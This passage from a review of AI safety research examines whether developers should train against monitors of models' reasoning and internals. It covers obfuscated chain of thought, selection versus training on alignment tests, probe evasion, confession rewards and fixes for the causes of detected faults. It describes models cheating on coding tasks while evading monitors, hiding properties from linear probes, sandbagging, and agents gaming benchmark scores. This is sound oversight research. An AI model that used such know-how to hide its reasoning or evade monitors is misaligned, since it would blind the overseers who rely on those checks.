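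Training against a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can still make its written reasoning less informative, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

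### Restoring informative reasoning

Some of the lost information can be recovered. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows, without using a monitor. For each prompt, the model generates $n$ pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output $i$ after reasoning $k$. The reward for output $i$ and its own reasoning is

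$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i},$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average of $p_{i1}, \dots, p_{in}$ and $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning, but averages 0.2 across all the reasoning generated for that prompt. The reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is 0.

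The team tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding problems while avoiding a monitor of its reasoning. At first, the monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating. After the new training, it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. In a comparison that rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught 3.9%, so the extra length explains little of the gain.

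That result also relied on a constraint that kept the output following any given reasoning close to what the model would have produced before. This discourages the model from giving its reasoning a new, private meaning. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions.

This reward can make monitoring easier by leading the model either to reveal what it was already doing or to switch to different reasoning and behaviour. The reward does not favour either outcome, so Anwar and colleagues also used held-out tests to measure how often the model really solved the problem. With the constraint, it did so 48.6% of the time, more often than under any other method they compared. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

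## Why selecting models with a test differs from training on it

Developers can leave a detector of bad behaviour out of the reward, run it on the finished model, and discard the model if it fails. In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that this is very different from training on the detector, even though the detector still affects which model reaches users. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises the example he used.

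### One good idea in ten

Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as they intend and isn't hiding other aims. Only one idea in ten works. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If the model fails, they discard it and start over with another random idea. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 attempts.

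| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All models | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developers have to train $1/0.18 \approx 5.6$ models on average to get one that does.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

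$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}}_{\text{odds after a pass}} = \underbrace{\frac{0.1}{0.9}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.9}{0.1}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} = 1.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. A second test that is equally accurate and makes independent errors multiplies the odds that a passing model is aligned by nine again. Of the 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass both tests, so 90% of those that pass are aligned. The developers now need about 11 attempts on average to get a model that passes both.

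MacDermott also assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes. If the developers penalise failure during training, gradient descent, which lowers the loss by making many small changes to the weights, may turn the failing model into the passing one. The 810 misaligned models that would have failed would then pass without becoming aligned. If all 1,000 models pass and 100 are aligned, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

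The 50% figure follows mathematically from the pass rates and the random choice of ideas. The 10% figure is a judgement about gradient descent, and MacDermott grants that nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training. The penalty might turn some of the 810 models into aligned ones. If it did so for 400 of them, a pass would again mean a 50% chance of alignment, and the developers would have needed only one attempt.

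Selecting models with a test is like using a surprise spelling test to choose pupils for a contest, whereas training with the penalty is like drilling the pupils on the test's 20 words beforehand, as the teacher did in the first section.

### When training on the test works better

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the conclusion that developers are always better off keeping a test out of training. Training on the test lowers the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. The product of the two gives the odds that a passing model is aligned. The last row of the table uses invented figures to show how training on a test could be the better choice.

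| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Attempts needed | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Penalty that only hides failures | 10% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Penalty that also improves models | 30% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | 56% |

According to the reply, the base rate might rise because a model's values may settle early in training, when it is still too weak to cheat the test. A penalty at that stage could steer it towards good values, even if the finished model could pass the test whatever its values were. A badly chosen test could have the opposite effect. For example, if developers reward models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly honest model with some faults will score lower than one that never admits any.

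The reply also argues that a short distance between passing and failing models is not enough to determine whether training on the test produces hidden misalignment, because the rest of the training objective matters too. Suppose misaligned models that fail the test have an ordinary training loss 10 units lower than misaligned models that pass. Adding a 1-unit penalty for failing will then change little. The penalty is more likely to produce hidden misalignment when the two kinds of model have the same ordinary loss.

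The cost of training also limits selection. With MacDermott's figures, developers who can afford only five training runs have a 37% chance that none of the resulting models passes the test. Developers who can afford only one run can't select at all, so they should care most about the chance that it produces an aligned model.

### Aligned, detected and undetected models

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a more general way to compare the options. Scheming here means hiding misaligned aims from developers, and a monitor is a detector that looks for it. The essay sorts the models that a training process might produce into three groups, whose probabilities add up to 1:

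- $A$ is the probability of an aligned model.
- $W$ is the probability of a misaligned model that the monitor catches at least some of the time.
- $S$ is the probability of a misaligned model that evades the monitor.

Training against the monitor removes the models in $W$, leaving only aligned models and undetected misaligned ones. Let $R$ be the factor by which training changes the ratio of $A$ to $S$. If $A'$ and $S'$ are the probabilities after training, then

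$$\frac{A'}{S'} = R\,\frac{A}{S}, \qquad A' + S' = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S' = \frac{S}{S + RA}.$$

Undetected misalignment does not rise if $S' \le S$, which requires $S + RA \ge 1$. Since $1 = A + W + S$, this means $RA \ge A + W$, or

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{W}{A}.$$

For example, suppose $A = 0.6$, $W = 0.3$ and $S = 0.1$. The threshold is $1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5$.

| $R$ | Aligned after training | Undetected misalignment after training |
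|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

When $R = 1$, training favours neither of the remaining groups, but the chance of undetected misalignment still rises from 10% to 14%. This is because removing $W$ splits its 30 percentage points of probability between $A$ and $S$ in proportion to their sizes. $S$ stays at 10% only if all 30 points go to aligned models, which would raise the ratio of $A$ to $S$ from 6 to 9.

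The more models the monitor catches, the more probability training has to redirect. If $S$ stays at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.1 when the monitor catches 10% of models and 3 when it catches 60%. In the essay's example of the second case, a developer checks several trained versions of a model, finds scheming in 60%, and assumes that at most 10% are scheming undetected. At least 30% are then aligned, so $R$ would have to be about 3. The essay advises against training here because there is little evidence that it would work that well.

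More examples of bad behaviour should make training more effective, but $W$ counts models, not examples. A thousand flagged answers from one trained version can be useful training material without implying that the process often produces misaligned models. If most versions give flagged answers, the process often goes wrong, and some of the models it produces are likely to become undetectable under pressure.

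### The alternative to training

The right threshold depends on what the developers would otherwise do with a model the monitor has caught. The condition $R \ge 1 + W/A$ compares training with leaving the model as it is. It counts only undetected misalignment as a danger, which makes sense if the developers would shelve a caught model or could control it safely.

Developers who would instead discard the model and train another should compare the two ways of removing $W$. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that restarting training after each detection acts as a filter with $R = 1$, provided the attempts are independent. In the worked example, discarding therefore also raises undetected misalignment from 10% to 14%. Training against the monitor leaves less undetected misalignment than discarding whenever $R$ is above 1, and it avoids the cost of training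 models that are then discarded.

The essay also covers developers who are about to hand over so much control that even a detectably misaligned model would be catastrophic. They may accept more undetected misalignment in exchange for a higher chance of alignment. By the same algebra, $A$ rises whenever $R$ is above $S/(S+W)$, which is only 0.25 in the example.

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned before any filtering, 9% are misaligned but pass the test, and 81% are misaligned and fail. Selection leaves equal numbers of aligned and undetected misaligned models, so $R$ is 0.9. It is slightly below 1 because the test also rejects a tenth of the aligned models. A penalty that only hides failures leaves 10% of models aligned and 90% misaligned but undetected, so $R$ is 0.1. MacDermott's case against training on the test is therefore that $R$ is far below 1 when a test is easy to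 get around.

### Can anyone estimate $R$?

Developers can't measure $R$ directly, because $S$ consists of the models their monitor misses. The essay suggests building several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, training against some and measuring the result with the others, though it acknowledges that the result might not carry over to situations nobody measured. The lie-detector experiments in the previous section are another reason for caution, since the same kind of training produced honest policies with one detector and evasive ones with a slightly weaker detector.

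Researchers also can't test a new detector on a model they know to be undetectable. The commenter who raised this adds that the border between $W$ and $S$ is probably fuzzy, because catching a schemer depends on effort, clues and luck. Researchers could work on models near the border and gradually push it back.

Another commenter objects that training against a monitor destroys a measuring device, and that researchers don't yet have enough unrelated monitors to replace it or to estimate $R$. The commenter adds that developers would have an incentive to declare success once the model's reasoning looked clean, and that outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong. The commenter would by default keep monitors as far from training as possible.

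The essay replies that this is not always practical. Some failures happen often but do little harm each time, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure repeatedly, and removing it could let them rely on the model for safety research. The essay acknowledges that its framework replaces a rough judgement about whether to train with a rough judgement about how well the training will generalise. The framework still seems useful because it shows that a developer who favours training must believe the effect is of a particular size.

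### When ideas fail together

MacDermott's 50% depends on each idea having an independent one-in-ten chance of working. But alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. The same researchers also tend to produce all the ideas, and successive training runs may differ only in a few settings. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* concludes that each failure should lower the developers' estimate of how good their remaining ideas are.

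This effect can be large. The table compares three cases in which the first model has a 10% chance of being aligned. Its figures show the probability that the first model to pass is aligned. In the middle case, there is a 20% chance that half of all ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. In the last, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none do.

| Failures before the first pass | Each idea independent | Half of ideas work, or none | All ideas work, or none |
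|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |

If none of a developer's ideas works, a developer who keeps trying will still get a pass eventually, because one in ten misaligned models passes the test. A pass on the first attempt is therefore much better evidence than a pass on the fourth, unless the attempts are independent. Developers who report that a model passed should also report how many earlier models failed.

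In the discussion of the original argument, MacDermott agreed that selection helps only when some ideas work and others don't. But MacDermott doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy, so testing would still be worthwhile.

A low base rate is a problem even with independent ideas. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass a test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this and suggests combining several independent tests. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, developers would have to train about 118 models to find one that passes all seven.

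### Reusing the same test

Developers usually decide what to try next based on earlier scores, and often keep the model with the highest score, rather than picking ideas at random and accepting the first one that passes. MacDermott acknowledges that selecting this way can overfit the test, meaning that models do well on its particular questions without improving in general.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how much reusing test data can inflate a score. The experiment used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip. Half were for training, and half were a holdout set for checking the results. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that were correlated with the label in both halves, in the same direction and above a minimum strength. The analyst then combined up to 500 of them into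 a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout set, although no classifier can be expected to do better than 50% on new data of this kind.

Each of those correlations arose by chance, and a typical one would improve accuracy on the holdout set by only about half a percentage point. Combining 500 of them adds up these small gains, while their random errors partly cancel out. The same thing could happen to a developer who uses one alignment test to evaluate hundreds of small changes to a training process, then combines the changes that seemed to help. The final model could pass the test comfortably even if none of the changes made it safer.

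Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what the analyst learns. It compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout set:

1. If the two are close, the analyst gets back only the training result, which reveals little more than that the holdout set agrees.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.
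3. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them involve overfitting. The analyst in the experiment no longer overfitted the holdout set when using Thresholdout. In a second experiment, where 20 of the numbers were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

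The same paper also analyses feedback by its length. After $k$ bits of feedback, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, so the chance that the next result is misleading grows by at most that factor. MacDermott's procedure does much better than this bound. The developers reach a sixth attempt only if the first five failed, so they learn nothing else about the test before choosing the sixth idea. They still get more chances of a lucky pass, but they can't adapt to the test's questions unless they read the transcripts to find out why a model failed. A penalty during training provides far more feedback than the transcripts do, because it can affect every weight at every step.

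These guarantees cover only errors from using a limited sample of questions, not a blind spot in the test itself. If the misaligned models that pass MacDermott's test were lucky with the questions, fresh questions of the same kind would work as an independent second test, and passing them would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 90%. But they would add nothing if the misaligned models passed because they behave well whenever they recognise a test.

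### How much overfitting happens in practice

Ordinary selection overfits less than it could in the worst case. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small image and language models. For each of 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, they repeatedly tried 30 random training settings and kept the best. Choosing by test score instead of by a separate validation set inflated average accuracy by 0.08 to 2.8 percentage points. In 35 of the 40 combinations, this was less than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of model types hardly changed, and the best one stayed the same on every benchmark. They note that random search makes weak use of feedback because it doesn't learn from earlier results. MacDermott's procedure is similar in this respect.

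A search that learns from earlier results can also avoid overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks. Agents told only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. Limiting feedback in this way guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the best model's measured error is within 4.7 percentage points of its true error, given 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples.

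The results were very different when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. Overfitting therefore depends on the searcher's goal as well as on how often it uses the test, which matters if developers let AI systems run the search.

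Tests that report several scores are also easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria itself grows with that logarithm, the required size can grow much faster, with the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models, then using the feedback to build a final entry. That entry falsely took first place in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it revealed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than the number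 of large models a developer could afford to train and discard. But alignment tests often report many separate scores, and developers can run them on variants of a model that cost little to make.

Selection can bring real gains even when some of the selected changes are not improvements. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), an agent repeatedly scored several candidate updates on the same 2,000 examples and adopted the best one. Nearly 20% of the adopted updates brought no real improvement, but the agent's total improvement still matched that of a method designed to prevent such mistakes.

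Two experiments applied selection to alignment itself. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model becomes broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it usually appeared late in training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and chose the latest one that showed no statistically significant loss of alignment. In five of the seven cases with emergent misalignment, choosing a checkpoint this way avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the task. However, a test can miss a small loss of alignment, so finding no significant difference does not show that the models were equally aligned.

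In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents saw each method's scores on three to five benchmarks per problem and used those scores to choose the next method. For all ten problems, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained baseline on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents used only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The researchers warn that the top scores are too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. In some of the runs they excluded for cheating, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

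For larger models, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a loop in which developers audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment they find, and retrain from an earlier point. This should find an aligned model faster than random attempts, because the developers learn from each failure. It also selects more strongly for models that pass the audits, because each change responds to what the audits found. The essay suggests that developers with many different, excellent tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening the tests. With only two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could produce a misaligned model that passes. These are rough guesses, and the essay notes that the risk also depends on how common misalignment is to begin with.

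## Proposals for keeping measurement and training apart

Developers test a model because they intend to act on the results, so most tests influence later models. But developers can choose which measurements they use to update the weights. Every proposal for separating measurement from training has a signal that trains the model, other signals that only measure it, a barrier between them, and a drawback.

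### Training only on outputs

The strictest proposal bans training on the results of any tool that reads a model's reasoning or internal activity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz named such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Developers would train only on the model's outputs and use its reasoning and internal activity only for measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, gave the main reason in 2022: training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both writers and agrees that training ordinary language models this way is almost certainly a bad idea.

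The barrier is only a rule, and developers have not always kept to it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly trained on its models' written reasoning by accident. OpenAI trains on reasoning deliberately in the first stage of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. Even when developers follow the rule, training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less revealing.

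The ban also excludes information that may not appear in a model's outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores job applications. A reader can see that an application mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the score depends on it. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose interest in this kind of training has drawn criticism.

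Researchers tested an extreme case with an image classifier. In the training images, land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water, so the classifier could label every image correctly from either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. The researchers then found a direction in the classifier's internal activity that tracked the background, and penalised the classifier for relying on it. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%. They found the direction using pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Developers who train only on outputs could have used the same pictures to train the classifier to give each bird the same label on both backgrounds. The experiment may therefore overstate how much developers would lose under a ban on training against internal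 activity.

### The dispute over proxies

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, opposes a general ban on training with model internals. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, such as a human rating or a probe's score. Most developers accept training on outputs and distrust training on reasoning, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason why outputs should be safe and internals forbidden. In his view, which proxies are safe is an empirical question. He adds that internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched.

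Nanda adds that training usually finds the easiest way to lower the loss. A probe has to withstand strong optimisation if the model can succeed only by evading it, but when an honest solution is almost as easy to learn as a dishonest one, the probe only has to give the honest one a slight advantage.

Bronson Schoen replied, in a comment reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that the important thing is to keep a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning that led to them, and then the internal activity behind the reasoning. If they train on internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and thinks a method should instead be shown not to cause obfuscation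 before they adopt it.

Nanda answered that model internals can provide many different tests, so if training defeats linear probes, non-linear probes and probes for other concepts may still work. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy. Nanda thinks critics should show that training breaks a tool that was already useful.

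I think Nanda and Schoen disagree less about the facts than about what developers should do before the facts are known. Both need to know which detectors still work after developers train on another one. Nanda expects little harm in the meantime because training on a model's internals would require awkward changes to companies' systems. A commenter was less reassured because they thought the changes would take a few days.

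John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to training on proxies in general, including ratings of outputs, so Nanda's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to Wentworth. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that Wentworth considers RLHF a uniquely bad alignment method because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. Wentworth instead proposes understanding how networks represent concepts, then writing the intended goal directly into the model.

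The essay's author doubts that this is feasible, and worries that continued learning after release would distort whatever developers had written into a model. The author tentatively favours training on some proxies, partly because current models, which developers trained on proxies, seem fairly well aligned. That evidence is unlikely to persuade Wentworth, whose argument implies that such models would look well aligned whether or not they were.

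### Dividing detectors between training and evaluation

Developers with several detectors can train on some and keep the rest for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends choosing a varied set whose failures are only weakly correlated. The misbehaviour that remains after training will mostly be the kind that the training detectors miss, so the evaluation detectors have to catch it.

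Suppose two detectors each miss a share $m$ of all misbehaviour, and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$. Of the cases that the training detector misses, the evaluation detector also misses

$$m + \phi(1-m).$$

The table shows the result when each detector catches 90% of misbehaviour before training.

| Correlation between misses | Remaining misbehaviour that the evaluation detector catches |
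|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

An evaluation detector that looks excellent on its own can therefore be nearly useless after training. The calculation also assumes that training removes everything the training detector catches and leaves the rest unchanged. But training can also produce new misbehaviour that both detectors miss. This may be why even the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training became less accurate.

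Detectors from different developers may not fail independently. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Each model agreed with the human labels 70–74% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two models would have agreed about 60% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time. When one of them disagreed with the human label, the other did too about four times in five. Some of these shared disagreements may be due to mistakes in the labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, a developer who trained on one of these judges would learn little by evaluating with the other.

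Detectors may be less likely to fail together if they examine different stages of a model's behaviour, from its internal activity and written reasoning to what an agent has done over several months. Schoen would train on the outputs and keep the earlier stages for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also allows for training on the earlier stages and evaluating with later ones.

The essay even suggests that developers might safely train on every detector if the detectors are varied enough, because a model could find it easier to learn to behave well than to evade them all. One commenter objected that developers should keep at least one measure held out except in an emergency. Another wanted developers to choose at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar, and thought written reasoning was the best candidate.

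The author partly agreed but pointed out that if developers never train on anything resembling a high-stakes situation, the model may not behave well in one. A test that differs more from the training signals gives more independent evidence, but training will have done less to help the model pass it.

### A frozen probe for training and a new one for evaluation

Nanda suggests training a model against a probe whose weights stay fixed, then fitting a new probe to the finished model for evaluation. A linear probe detects a property, such as deception, along one direction in the model's internal activity. If training moves the property to another direction, the old probe misses it, but a new one can still detect it.

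Nanda worries more about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. Each new probe finds the property in its latest location, and training then pushes the model to move it again. Eventually the model might represent the property in a way that no simple probe can read. A commenter replied that a model that has moved a property from one linear direction to another will probably do the same next time, so each refit is no riskier than the original decision to train on a probe. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to make the property impossible to probe. Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective, which gives developers a reason to use the riskier method.

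Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, compared training against frozen probes with training against continuously updated ones. They used harmfulness probes to train two language models that readily answered harmful requests, and dishonesty probes to train a third model. With frozen harmfulness probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Continuously updating the probes made harmful answers much less common. The third model's honesty score on a test that pressures models to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

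The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For harmfulness, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before.

Nanda was right that refitting makes training more effective, but the harm Nanda feared did not appear in these runs. With the frozen probes, developers could measure the problem but not fix it. Even the improved models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often gave disrupted text or changed the subject, as when one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

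The way the score enters training may matter more than whether the probe is frozen. Let $z_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for response $y$, read from a model with weights $\theta$. The average score over the model's own responses changes with the weights as follows:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[z_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, z_\theta(y)\big].$$

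Training on the first term makes high-scoring responses less likely. Training on the second makes the same response score lower by changing the internal activity that the probe reads. If developers use the score only as a reward, they drop the second term. Internal activity can still change as a side effect, but training no longer directly optimizes it to lower the score.

Fel and colleagues tested the difference on two tasks. In one, a model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. In the other, they penalised harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probe worked before and after training.

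| Behaviour | Before training | After training, with gradients through the probe | After training, with the score used only as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Giving harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

On the harmfulness task, letting gradients through reduced the original probe's performance whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe. New linear probes restored most of the lost performance on both tasks.

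The team also tested the models from the arithmetic task on chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file. Without a penalty, training on arithmetic had raised the rate of cheating at chess from 30% to 99%. The models trained with a probe penalty cheated in at most 0.4% of chess episodes and solved more puzzles honestly than the original model. This behaviour is better evidence of improvement than a low probe score, because the researchers never trained on chess.

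A new linear probe can also fail. In the image classifier, Fel and colleagues removed every linear trace of the background from a middle layer while training continued. A new linear probe at that layer scored only 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later. An auditor who tried only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the classifier no longer represented the background. This intervention is harsher than a probe penalty, but it shows that the kind of hidden representation Nanda worries about is possible.

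The team therefore recommends a series of tests that differ more and more from the training probe:

1. the original probe
2. a new linear probe on the same layer
3. a non-linear probe on the same layer
4. a probe on another layer
5. a separate model that reads the text.

If the original probe fails but a new linear probe works, the model probably now represents the property along a different direction. If only a non-linear probe works, the model now represents the property in a more complicated way.

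Each new probe requires labelled examples, and both teams mainly tested their probes on examples from existing datasets. A high score shows that the trained model still represents the difference between those good and bad examples, but not that the probe would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour by the model itself. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found that retrained probes regained high accuracy, but they could not tell whether training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic outputs.

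### A separate reward for reports

Developers can also ask a model to report on its own conduct after it answers, and reward the report separately for accuracy. Admitting a fault then does not lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI explored this approach in 2025 under the name "confessions".

Suppose a model earns 10 points when its code passes the tests, whether it solves the problem or cheats, and 2 points for an accurate report. The table compares this arrangement with one in which admitting to cheating cancels the 10 points.

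| Behaviour | Admission cancels the answer's reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 2 | 12 |
| Cheats and denies it | 10 | 10 |
| Solves the problem and reports accurately | 12 | 12 |

When a model's report is rewarded separately from its work, a model that cheats gets more reward by admitting it than by denying it, whereas it would do better to deny it if admissions were penalized. But a model that cheats and confesses gets as much reward as one that solves the problem, so the reports don't discourage cheating, and developers have to discourage it some other way.

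The scheme also needs a judge that can check the reports. If the judge rejects a share $q$ of false denials and a share $e$ of true admissions, admitting a fault brings a higher expected reward than denying it whenever $q > e$. Even a weak judge can therefore encourage honesty, provided it seldom rejects true admissions. For faults that leave no evidence, $q$ may be close to zero, and the reward then gives the model little incentive to admit them.

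Defining the two rewards separately does not separate their effects inside the model, because both update the same weights. Training also shapes the reports, so developers need to check them on held-out cases where they know the truth. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists monitors based on confessions among the detectors that developers could train on. If developers used such a monitor to penalise answers, denial would earn the model more reward, as in the table's first column.

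### Repairing the cause of a detection

When a detector finds misbehaviour, developers can look for the cause and fix it instead of penalising the output. The detector's score then never enters the reward, and its findings affect the model only through changes to the training environment, the data or the principles developers want the model to follow.

The simplest approach is to repair the training environment. If a model passes coding tests by editing them, developers can make the tests impossible to edit. Penalizing detected cheating would still let a model earn reward by hiding it, whereas the repair removes that reward whether or not the cheating would have been detected. But the repair closes only that loophole, and someone has to understand the problem well enough to fix it.

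*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests asking a language model to describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality and to propose a principle that would rule it out. Developers could then teach the principle through constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and learns from the revisions. A broad principle might also cover versions of the misbehaviour that the detector misses, but the essay gives no experimental evidence for this.

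Repairing the data is difficult. In the forbidden-file experiment, Fel and colleagues removed every attempt in which the model opened the file, but this prevented cheating in only one of three runs. According to the essay, a model that another team trained on outputs already filtered for cheating still learned to cheat.

Preference training can make a model worse even when no individual example looks bad. Fel and colleagues studied a model that became more sycophantic after preference training, meaning it abandoned its answer more often when a user challenged it. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a probe helped only slightly.

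The likely cause was how the developers built the dataset. Most of the preferred responses came from a large model, and the rejected ones from a small model that was less than a tenth as sycophantic. The trained model seems to have learned the general difference between the two. Penalising its reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy prevented the increase and kept the other benefits of training, but this brings the model's internals back into training. To avoid that, developers could try pairing models that are equally sycophantic, though they would first have to suspect that the pairing was causing the problem.

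Inoculation prompting is a repair that does not require a detector. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the request instead of adopting it in general. In the sycophancy experiment, inoculation prompting worked no better than training less.

Repairs still adapt the training process to the detector, so repeating them many times carries the same risk as reusing a test for selection. The essay favors repairs more for careless work and cheating than for scheming. According to the essay, developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

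### Updating desires but not beliefs

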